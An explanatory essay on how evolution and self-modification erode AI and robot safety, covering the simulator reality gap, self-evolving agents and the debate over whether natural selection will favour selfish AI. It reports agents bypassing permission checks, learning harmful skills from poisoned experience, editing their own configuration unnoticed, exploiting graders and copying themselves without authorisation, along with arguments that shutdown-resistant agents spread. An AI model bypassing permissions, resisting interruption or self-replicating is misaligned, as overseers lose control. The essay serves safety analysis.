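Designers usually evolve robots in a simulator because physical trials are slow and can damage the robot. The reality gap is the difference between a robot's behaviour in the simulator and its behaviour in the world. Selection tends to widen this gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that engineers usually know where their simulator is inaccurate and avoid relying on it there, whereas an optimisation algorithm favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors.

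Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and treated the landing as very gentle. The controller would have kept passing further tests in the same simulator, even though it could have destroyed a real aircraft.

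Simulator tests can also miss harm when the simulator leaves out things the robot might damage. Lehman notes that most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain little besides walls and the objects needed for the task. If a simulator contains no vases, a robot's perfect record there is no evidence that it will avoid breaking them in a home.

Mouret and colleagues measured the reality gap for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined its gait, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but 411 on the physical robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, while the simulated ones were fairly similar. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly and was less accurate for unstable gaits, where small errors have large effects.

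Since the gait depended on only two numbers, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. But many gaits worked well in both, which suggested that the search could deal with the mismatch by learning which gaits the simulator modelled reliably.

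Their method, called the transferability approach, works as follows:

1. The computer evolves a population of 40 gaits in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait that differs most from the others, and the researchers try it on the physical robot.
3. The computer compares the robot's real path with the simulated one. From these few comparisons, it estimates how well every other gait will transfer to reality.
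4. It selects for both distance in simulation and estimated transferability.
5. At the end, the researchers take the gait that travels furthest in simulation among those whose estimated transferability is above a chosen threshold.

In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), the resulting gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. Compared with gaits evolved only in simulation, it covered less distance in simulation but more than two and a half times as much on the real robot. The researchers allowed about ten real trials. The method also beat 20 trials of evolution directly on the robot, and evolution in simulation followed by fine-tuning on the robot. It did not find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1.5 metres.

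Nick Jakobi's earlier method adds noise to the parts of a simulation that designers do not trust, so that evolution cannot depend on them. It had some success with a six-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues point out that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding where to add noise or how much. The transferability approach avoids that decision by learning from real trials.

These results are good evidence that a few physical trials can greatly improve average performance, at least for a simple robot. They do not show that the method prevents rare accidents, since ten trials would almost certainly miss a failure that happened once in 1,000 walks. The physical trials also influence which gaits survive, so the designer needs to run new trials for the final test.

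Even a robot that crosses the reality gap may fail in a different room. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues note that researchers usually test evolved controllers in only one or a few environments, which does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Mouret and colleagues report promising results from a search that tests most candidates in a few environments, tests some of them in many, and learns to predict which candidates will do well in environments where they have not been tested.

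### Whether evolution makes systems robust

Some researchers see evolution as a possible remedy for unforeseeable failures. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning neglects Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty that no one can express in probabilities. Developers normally collect the situations they expect, train a system on them and hope it will cope with the rest. Biological evolution has no list of expected situations, yet many organisms cope well with completely new ones.

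Zebra mussels are the paper's main example. In the late 1980s, they travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in the ballast tanks of ships. Their ancestors had never lived there, but the mussels spread rapidly and outcompeted native species. The paper attributes this kind of robustness to four features of biological evolution:

- Lineages have to persist through whatever happens, with no fixed end point.
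- Evolution keeps producing many different ways of living, which amount to different bets on the future.
- Each species' adaptations create new situations that test the others.
- Almost anything about an organism can change, including how it learns.

Designers can prepare for surprises without predicting them. An aircraft that carries extra fuel can survive many emergencies that no one listed in advance, although the fuel makes an ordinary flight slightly less efficient. Animals have similar general safeguards, such as a fear of the unfamiliar. A search that scores behaviour only under ordinary conditions would tend to remove such safeguards as waste.

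Lehman and colleagues do not claim that evolutionary algorithms already provide this robustness. They concede that most lack the four features, because they search for the best solution in a fixed environment and their populations soon become uniform. Simulated worlds in which organisms compete for resources are closer to nature, but Lehman and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether these worlds produce robustness to unforeseen situations. Some open-ended methods have improved performance in new environments, but only in environments of the same kind as those used in training.

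The biological evidence therefore shows that evolution can produce robust organisms, but not that it usually does. Invasive species are a biased sample because people notice the species that spread, such as mussels that clog pipes, and rarely hear of those that arrived and died out. Frank (2026) writes in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that solutions found by natural selection may be general, or may suit past challenges so closely that they fail when the environment changes.

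Robustness is also different from safety. The mussels' robustness in surviving and reproducing was a problem for the people whose water intakes they blocked. A household robot that could pursue the rattle of grit in any home would be more dangerous than one that stopped when it could not interpret its surroundings.

Biological robustness also depends on variety within a population, because when conditions change, many individuals die but those that happen to suit the new conditions survive. A company that releases a million copies of its best robot gives up that variety, even if the robot came from a varied population. Lehman and colleagues warn that identical copies can fail together, as when hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same rare weather on the same day. Testing one robot at a time would not reveal this risk.

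Lehman and colleagues suggest doing this filtering earlier, during development. Designers could train many different solutions for ordinary conditions, then repeatedly discard those that fail in unusual conditions devised by people or language models. Robots that had learned different ways to clean might all do well in ordinary homes, but only some would cope with a flooded kitchen or a power cut. The failures would then happen in the laboratory rather than in people's homes. Designers would need new unusual cases for the final test, because the remaining robots would have been selected for passing the earlier ones.

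## Systems that go on evolving after release

Some systems keep changing after their final test, so its results apply only to the version tested. The developer sets the update loop before release. This loop turns experience into changes, so the system adds memories, writes skills, revises its prompts or rewrites its code while people use it. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved in an isolated experiment, but these systems may evolve while working with customers' files.

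*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if some signal of success guides its changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that stores every conversation does not qualify, because no signal of success guides what it keeps. A self-evolving agent is often a single lineage, but its skill library can behave like a population, in which new skills appear, useful ones get reused and revised, and others drop out.

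### From a passing error to an inherited one

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first gives one unsafe answer and saves nothing. The second saves the workaround as a skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later jobs. If developers train a model on records of those jobs, the model may learn the workaround too, and deleting the original record would then not remove the problem.

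A stored skill can also become unsafe without any initial mistake. In another of their examples, a robot learns a fast reaching movement in an empty workspace and later uses it near people. The stored skill did not include the requirement that the workspace be empty.

Gong and colleagues suggest measuring how much selection adds to the risk. Suppose an agent proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that leads to them 30% of the time. The average is 20%, so if the evaluator always accepts the second, selection adds 10 percentage points. This is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to risk, a trait that no one scored. Developers can calculate it only if they also keep and test the rejected updates.

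### When a safety verdict expires

Sheth and colleagues state formally what it means for a safety verdict to expire. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A does, and let M(t) be what an observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is R(t, A) = E[h(A) | M(t)], and ε is the highest acceptable risk. The verdict fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

R(t, A(t′)) ≤ ε and R(t, A(t*)) > ε.

For example, an overseer who accepts a risk of up to 1% might estimate in January that an agent's February version will carry a risk of 0.5% and its December version 3%. Approving the February version would then be little reason to approve the December one.

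Novelty alone does not guarantee this, as the chess problem generator showed. As written, the condition covers only dangers the observer can already foresee, because both estimates use what is known at time t. In a worse case, the overseer would estimate 0.5% for both versions in January and discover the 3% only in December. To cover that case, the second estimate would have to use what the observer knows at t*.

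Researchers have measured how often approvals of single actions expire, but not approvals of whole systems. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that in five simulated environments, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed when the check was applied eight steps later. With such a wide range, a standard expiry period would be too long for some systems and needlessly short for others.

An approval can instead list the events that would end it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) will remain valid and why. The case under review argued that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers pointed out that the developer was working to add many of those abilities, since they also make a product more useful.

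### Experiments on misevolution

Misevolution is a loss of safety caused by a system's own updates, without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for it in systems that changed their memory, workflow, tools or model weights.

In the memory test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarised its experience as written strategies. In the workflow test, AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that the model Qwen2.5-72B followed to solve programming problems. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code. As a simple remedy, they also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that urged caution.

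| Test and measure | Before evolving | After evolving | With the cautionary sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The caution restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The evolved workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each problem and combined them. This tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful. The cause of the memory result is less certain, because a long block of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse even if it came from somewhere else.

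Another experiment gave agents memories of past actions and the feedback those actions had received, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases with these memories and never without them. A reminder to treat memories only as references cut the rate to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment shows that agents will follow bad lessons but doesn't measure how often they would learn them.

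In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent learned bad behaviour by itself. Its responses to ten test queries stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Training on self-made tasks reduced safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them, and found that safety fell steadily over 200 training steps. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

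The results for tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for a riskier second one. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. In nearly half of these, the tool was sound but the agent applied it without a necessary check. An agent that wrote new code for each task might make similar mistakes, so these results do not show how much harm came from reuse.

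### Harm that outlasts its cause

A later study, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed unsafe skills from the task that produced them to the task where they did damage. It paired four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of turning experience into skills, for a total of 21 combinations. All of them used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

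Each of the 25 test episodes had 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped everything except the skill library between tasks, so any harm that carried over had to come through the library. In one example, a user asks an agent to install a script that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends that person's files to the same outside server.

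All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The average rate of harm in that session was 13.1%, but it fell to 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. The study is therefore strong evidence that self-evolving agents preserve bad instructions, but much weaker evidence that they become harmful without them.

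Shao and colleagues tested whether agents that had done ordinary work would still refuse harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues counted the harm agents did while carrying out harmless requests, so their results do not contradict each other. Ordinary experience may weaken refusals without often causing harm by itself. *TAME* (2026) also found that agents became less trustworthy overall as they accumulated memories from benign tasks.

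A small amount of malicious experience can greatly increase harm. In two of the combinations, three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The 16.0% starting level is far above the 1.5% average for harmless experience, so these two combinations may be unusual. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates hardly reduced the harm, because the unsafe step stayed in the skill while the agent improved the rest of it.

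Mao and colleagues also built a mitigation in which one model looks for unsafe passages in each new skill and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. When the agent looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have been involved in harm. A second version keeps an edited skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. They tested both versions on the agent OpenClaw with two methods of evolving skills.

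| Mitigation | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in the new session | Harmless work completed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| First version | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Second version | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so agents did harm in six tasks with the first version, seven with SecureClaw and eight with the second version. Those differences are too small to rank the three on safety. SecureClaw let the agent complete more work, but it also left many more unsafe skills in circulation, which could matter over a longer period than three tasks. None of the mitigations greatly reduced the share of malicious tasks that agents carried out, which was 70.4% without mitigation and 66.0% with the first version.

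### When the judge changes too

A developer can track a system's safety over time only if the way it is measured stays the same. Evaluator drift is a change in the standards an evaluator uses to judge updates. It can happen when developers retrain the evaluator on the outputs of the system it scores.

Suppose a judge gives a household robot 60 points for gentleness. After both the judge and the robot are updated, the new judge gives the new robot 70. The developer can find out what changed by having each judge score both versions of the robot.

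| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 60 | 72 |
| New robot | 58 | 70 |

The reported gain of 10 points combines 12 points from a more lenient judge with a 2-point loss in gentleness. Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) would add a protected reference that neither version of the judge can influence. Without one, comparing the two judges' scores cannot show which judge is right.

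Standards can drift even if their wording stays fixed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes to measure this as 1 minus the correlation between a judge's current scores and its original scores for the same answers. This would detect a judge that had started to rank answers differently, but it would miss the lenient judge above, because adding 12 points to every score leaves the correlation at 1 and the measured drift at zero.

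Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured how much a loop's own judge can overstate its gains. They trained driving policies in simulation and compared the gains measured by the loop's judge with those measured by a sealed judge, which the loop could not access or influence. The sealed judge scored driving in Boston, a city not used in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first round, the loop's judge overstated the gain by 0.095 when trained on its own verdicts and by 0.045 when trained on correct scores.

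Better labels therefore removed about half the error. Much of the rest can come from real improvements that do not carry over to a new place. Of 15 policies that did worse in Boston, 8 had truly improved on the loop's own data, so even a perfect judge that saw only that data would have kept them.

Freezing the judge does not fully solve the problem either, because the judge may be unable to assess the new kinds of output that the system learns to produce. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that an evaluator improved more when it trained on current outputs, and could get worse if it kept training on old ones. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained alongside the model it scored rose from 92.61% to 93.95% on a separate test of judges. Changing the judge can therefore improve it, but a check outside the loop is needed to confirm the improvement. *Reward Hacking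 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that learn only from their own signals often fail and still need preference data from people.

### What an assessment would have to cover

Gong and colleagues propose four units of assessment, and each covers something that the one before it can miss. For the coding agent, they might look like this:

| Unit | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
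| State | How often does this version bypass permissions? | What the next update will change |
| Accepted update | Is the rate higher than in the last version, on the same fixed test? | Small increases that add up |
| Trajectory | How has the rate moved over many updates, and did the fault return after a repair? | Effects on other systems |
| Lineage | Which later skills, models and agents inherited the shortcut? | Copies that no one recorded |

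Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful actions by no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 100 updates, the rate could be 10 points higher even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its parent would reveal the cumulative increase.

Two updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. If one skill collects log files and another sends reports to an outside address, an agent that uses both could leak any passwords in the logs. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem.

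Lineages are the hardest unit to assess because two agents with the same fault may have inherited it from a common source or learned it separately from similar tasks. Provenance records can suggest how the fault arose, but to confirm this, researchers have to remove the suspected source and test the descendants. Gong and colleagues describe such experiments but do not run them.

### Fixed parts, outside checks and rollback

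Some components should not evolve. In the coding example, the agent could propose new skills but could not edit the security tests or widen its own permissions. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that works this way. It can rewrite much of its own software, but the system rejects any edit to a protected file, and the agent cannot read the code that grades it. These protections prevent tampering but do not correct a grader's mistakes, and two of the graders that the operators had written were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them.

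The controls for stopping the system should also be outside the loop. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that modifies its own core, while a separate channel lets the operator halt it, replace it or restore an earlier version. The agent once deleted nearly all of its unsaved work, and a recovery mechanism activated. This single incident shows only that the mechanism can work.

Better evidence supports checking an update before it takes effect. Huang and colleagues kept a new policy only if fresh trials under the sealed judge showed an improvement with 95% confidence, and otherwise went back to the old one. In one set of driving comparisons, this rule accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. A 5% chance of error in each round still allows up to five wrong decisions, on average, over 100 rounds. The trials measured driving scores, and a sealed test for rare accidents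 would need far more trials.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) addresses updates that the existing evaluator scores equally. In one of its small grid worlds, an agent can reach its destination by two routes of equal length that get the same score, but one route disturbs sushi on a conveyor belt. DoppelVet searches for an alternative update with the same score but different behaviour, runs both updates from the same starting point, and uses a language model to judge which is less safe.

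In grid worlds simple enough for the method to list the possible programs, it reduced the share of runs that became less safe over ten generations from 30.39% to 0.43%. In customer-service conversations, it gave a harmful update a higher risk score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, up from 68%. The method only compares updates, so the safer of two may still be dangerous.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one component at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and rejects the change if safety or useful work suffers. A small model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour fell from 56.45 to 12.27. The researchers had also retrained the model, so the result does not show how much the rejection rule contributed.

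Rollback restores software, but it cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as breaking a vase or sending an email. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends spending limits and separate authorisation for actions with serious consequences. Restoring one component may also leave in place skills that the agent derived from the faulty version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of test questions before each update, repeating them after later updates, and rolling back if behaviour has drifted. Methods for finding and repairing everything derived from a bad update remain largely proposals.

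### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators already deal with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original application, so the manufacturer can make them later without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has to describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. The latest version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

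The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that come from a system learning after release do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The FDA reviews the American plan, whereas many providers of high-risk systems in the EU carry out their own assessment.

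Both rules suit changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, such as retraining a scanner's software on new images within stated accuracy limits. A skill that an agent invents is harder to describe beforehand. A provider could describe the update loop and its limits instead of the individual changes, but would then need evidence that the limits hold for updates no one has seen.

Aviation has more detailed rules about when an approval lapses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in developing aircraft systems. The standard specifies which changes require a new qualification, and an applicant who claims that a change does not require one must prove it. By contrast, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that robot standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed before release, and that it is unclear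 who would be responsible for an injury caused by behaviour that evolved later.

All these rules also depend on someone noticing unplanned changes. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

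## Selection that no one sets

A self-evolving agent changes in response to a signal its developer chose, such as a test score or a customer's rating. Selection can also happen without anyone choosing a signal. If programs copy themselves imperfectly and some versions leave more copies than others, those versions become more common. Fitness is then the rate at which a program multiplies, which nobody has to define or measure.

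### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a small world of this kind. The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions, and started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each program received short turns of processor time, and random errors occasionally changed an instruction. When the memory was nearly full, an automatic "reaper" began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could read and run each other's code.

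Parasites usually emerged within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could run in well under an hour. The original program measured its own length by searching for a marker at its end. A single mutation could turn another marker, about halfway through, into a second end marker. The mutant then calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that size, which lacked the copying routine and could reproduce only by running a neighbour's.

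Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and some parasites then evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved next, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

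Ray had not rewarded any of this, but his settings affected which programs did well. Giving every program turns of the same length favoured short programs, while other settings favoured long ones or neither. According to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), reproductive success in Tierra ultimately depends on copying speed, whereas users of Avida can reward particular computations. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that Tierra did not really support open-ended evolution.

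Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without anyone selecting for it. Its programs could exploit only each other, though, because outside the simulated computer they were just data. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on real ones might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries could expose AI to natural selection, with bad results for people. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

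1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate them.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Under competition, selfish traits help a system spread.
5. Selfish traits will therefore become more common, and the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal spread. AI systems plainly meet them, but so do web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples. Internet Explorer died out, and its successor uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Since browsers are harmless, the argument that selection makes AI dangerous depends mostly on the claim about selfish traits.

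Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second company's agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in daily operations that removing it would disrupt them. The second agent is more likely to survive and be copied in later ones.

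A harmful trait spreads only if its advantage exceeds the penalty for it. If 1% of agents break rules when they can get away with it, and companies copy these agents 10% more often than others in each generation, the rule-breakers will make up about 54% of all agents after 50 generations. But if people find and remove more than one in eleven of the rule-breakers per generation, they will become rarer instead.

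The definition of selfishness is also too broad to support the conclusion, because it includes caring for others. A parent who cares for a child spreads their own genes, and an AI system that cares for its users may spread because they like it. Selection for spreading could therefore favour real concern for people. To support the alarming conclusion, Hendrycks has to show that harmful ways of spreading outcompete helpful ones.

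Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that competition can reduce transparency, a property that helps with safety. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, since a network can be opaque without doing anything to spread itself.

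### Selection by people

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning includes breeding by people, but the claim that selection usually produces selfish creatures comes from wild organisms, whose reproduction nobody controls. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test current AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to build, copy and retire. Many dogs are meek because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding.

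A Siberian experiment shows how effective such selection can be. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents by how they reacted to people. Ecoffet and colleagues note that these foxes became tame in about 30 generations. Belyaev's team also bred a line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive. In both lines, people chose which foxes reproduced, and the behaviour that evolved depended on their choices.

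Boudry and Friederich draw the same lesson from fighting dogs and warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI for lethality while keeping full control over its reproduction.

Breeders can also produce selfish animals unintentionally. The egg breeders described earlier decided which hens reproduced, yet they bred deadly aggression, which their egg counts did not measure. The fox breeders, by contrast, scored tameness directly. Control over reproduction therefore protects people mainly against traits they look for and can detect.

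Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding and replies that competition leaves developers little choice. A company that selects a cautious agent may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so competition largely determines what looks like a breeder's decision. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and regulators and courts punish failures. The bombing of a Pan Am flight in 1988, for example, exposed serious security lapses and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

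These industries show that a market can select for safety when accidents are visible and people can tell who caused them. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses and more ways to fail than a reactor, and is harder to understand. They do not think this makes selection blind, since farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. But that breeding sometimes produced unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

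Deception is another difficulty, because a system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is right for deliberate deception, but it does not cover cases like Ofria's Avida organisms, which evolved to behave differently under test without having any intentions.

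### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, with *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The paper warns about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder settings, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, in which selection arises from an open environment.

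Evolving systems could do harm long before they matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals though it has no intelligence. *Robot Evolution* argues similarly that physical robots could do serious damage with only the intelligence of an animal.

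Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself may become unsafe. They say that AI developers will select for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). They argue that animal breeders, in contrast, selected for traits that do not affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk.

That description fits cattle better than dogs or foxes, whose breeders selected directly for controllability. The fox experiment is therefore evidence that people can breed for obedience, but it provides little evidence about breeding for intelligence, because nobody chose those foxes for their ability to solve problems or open cages.

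Boudry uses chess computers to test whether systems become harder to control as they become more capable. Developers have improved chess computers for decades, and they now far outplay the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess computer can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and deals with people could use greater ability to get around its restrictions.

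If ability does tend to reduce controllability, developers can select for both. Suppose the two traits vary equally and have a genetic correlation of −0.4, and developers can measure both exactly. If they select on ability alone, controllability falls by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation that ability rises. If they give controllability 0.4 times as much weight as ability, controllability stays constant and ability improves 92% as fast as it would if they selected on ability alone.

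An 8% loss of progress is a small sacrifice, although a competitor that does not accept it will get ahead, as Hendrycks would predict. Measurement is the larger problem, because if the test rewards systems that only appear controllable, giving it more weight may make apparent control more common without preserving actual control.

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in PNAS, arguing that current AI is still domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour. A test of behaviour can easily miss a rare failure, even a catastrophic one.

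Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that animal breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour with no idea of the underlying genetics. This is true, but a dog that turns on its owner once in its life injures one person, whereas identical copies of an AI system can all fail together.

The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of doing without a technology. In his view, excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. His objection is weaker against narrow rules, and he supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The ban would block few useful AI products, since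 most do not need to copy themselves freely.

### Where breeding ends

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which breeds coding agents by their benchmark scores, is a disputed case of selection that no one sets. Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues describe such techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem setting, because the search is open-ended and improves the system's ability to modify itself. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks and that no agent reproduced on its own in the outside world.

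Boudry's argument is stronger. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents, and the researchers could stop the experiment at any time. But no person examined each new agent before it reproduced, and the score measured only coding, so other traits could change unnoticed. We therefore cannot predict what will evolve just from knowing that the system is a breeder setting and who can stop it.

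Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and alter AI systems, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform that adapts its model may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how people produced most crops and dogs. He adds that because these breeders select for different traits, one selfish type is less likely to prevail.

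Having breeders with different goals protects against a trait only if they don't all select for it. Suppose 100 groups adapt the same open model to 100 different jobs, and each finds that agents that ignore interruptions finish more work. None wants an agent that is hard to stop, but all copy these agents more often. The trait would spread in every group, as a taste for human company has spread in nearly every breed of dog.

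Such a setting is not a full ecosystem, because people still decide what to copy. But nobody can withdraw all the copies, which removes one of the main advantages of breeding. Boudry also notes that the harm from systems bred for engagement or attack comes from human motives, not blind evolution. That matters for assigning responsibility but makes little difference to the victims.

The clearest boundary is where systems start to reproduce without anyone's permission. Biologists call the corresponding change in animals and plants feralisation. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the subject, observes that domestication can make organisms less fit for the wild, yet many have established themselves there. Müller and colleagues report that some current AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, though they do not attribute this ability to evolution.

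### Why incomplete eradication breeds resistance

If self-copying agents escaped, attempts to delete them would act as selection, because the agents that a removal tool missed would produce the next generation. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, and insects to pesticides.

Suppose a million agents are at large, and one in 100,000 happens to resist a tool for deleting them. Each use of the tool deletes 99.9% of the ordinary agents and none of the resistant ones. The survivors then multiply until there are a million again.

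| Use of the tool | Resistant agents beforehand | Share of all agents deleted | Resistant share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99.9% | 1% |
| Second | 9,900 | 98.9% | 91% |
| Third | 909,000 | 9% | more than 99.9% |

The tool seems to work almost perfectly twice and then fails. Resistance can develop without anyone designing it and without the agents wanting to survive.

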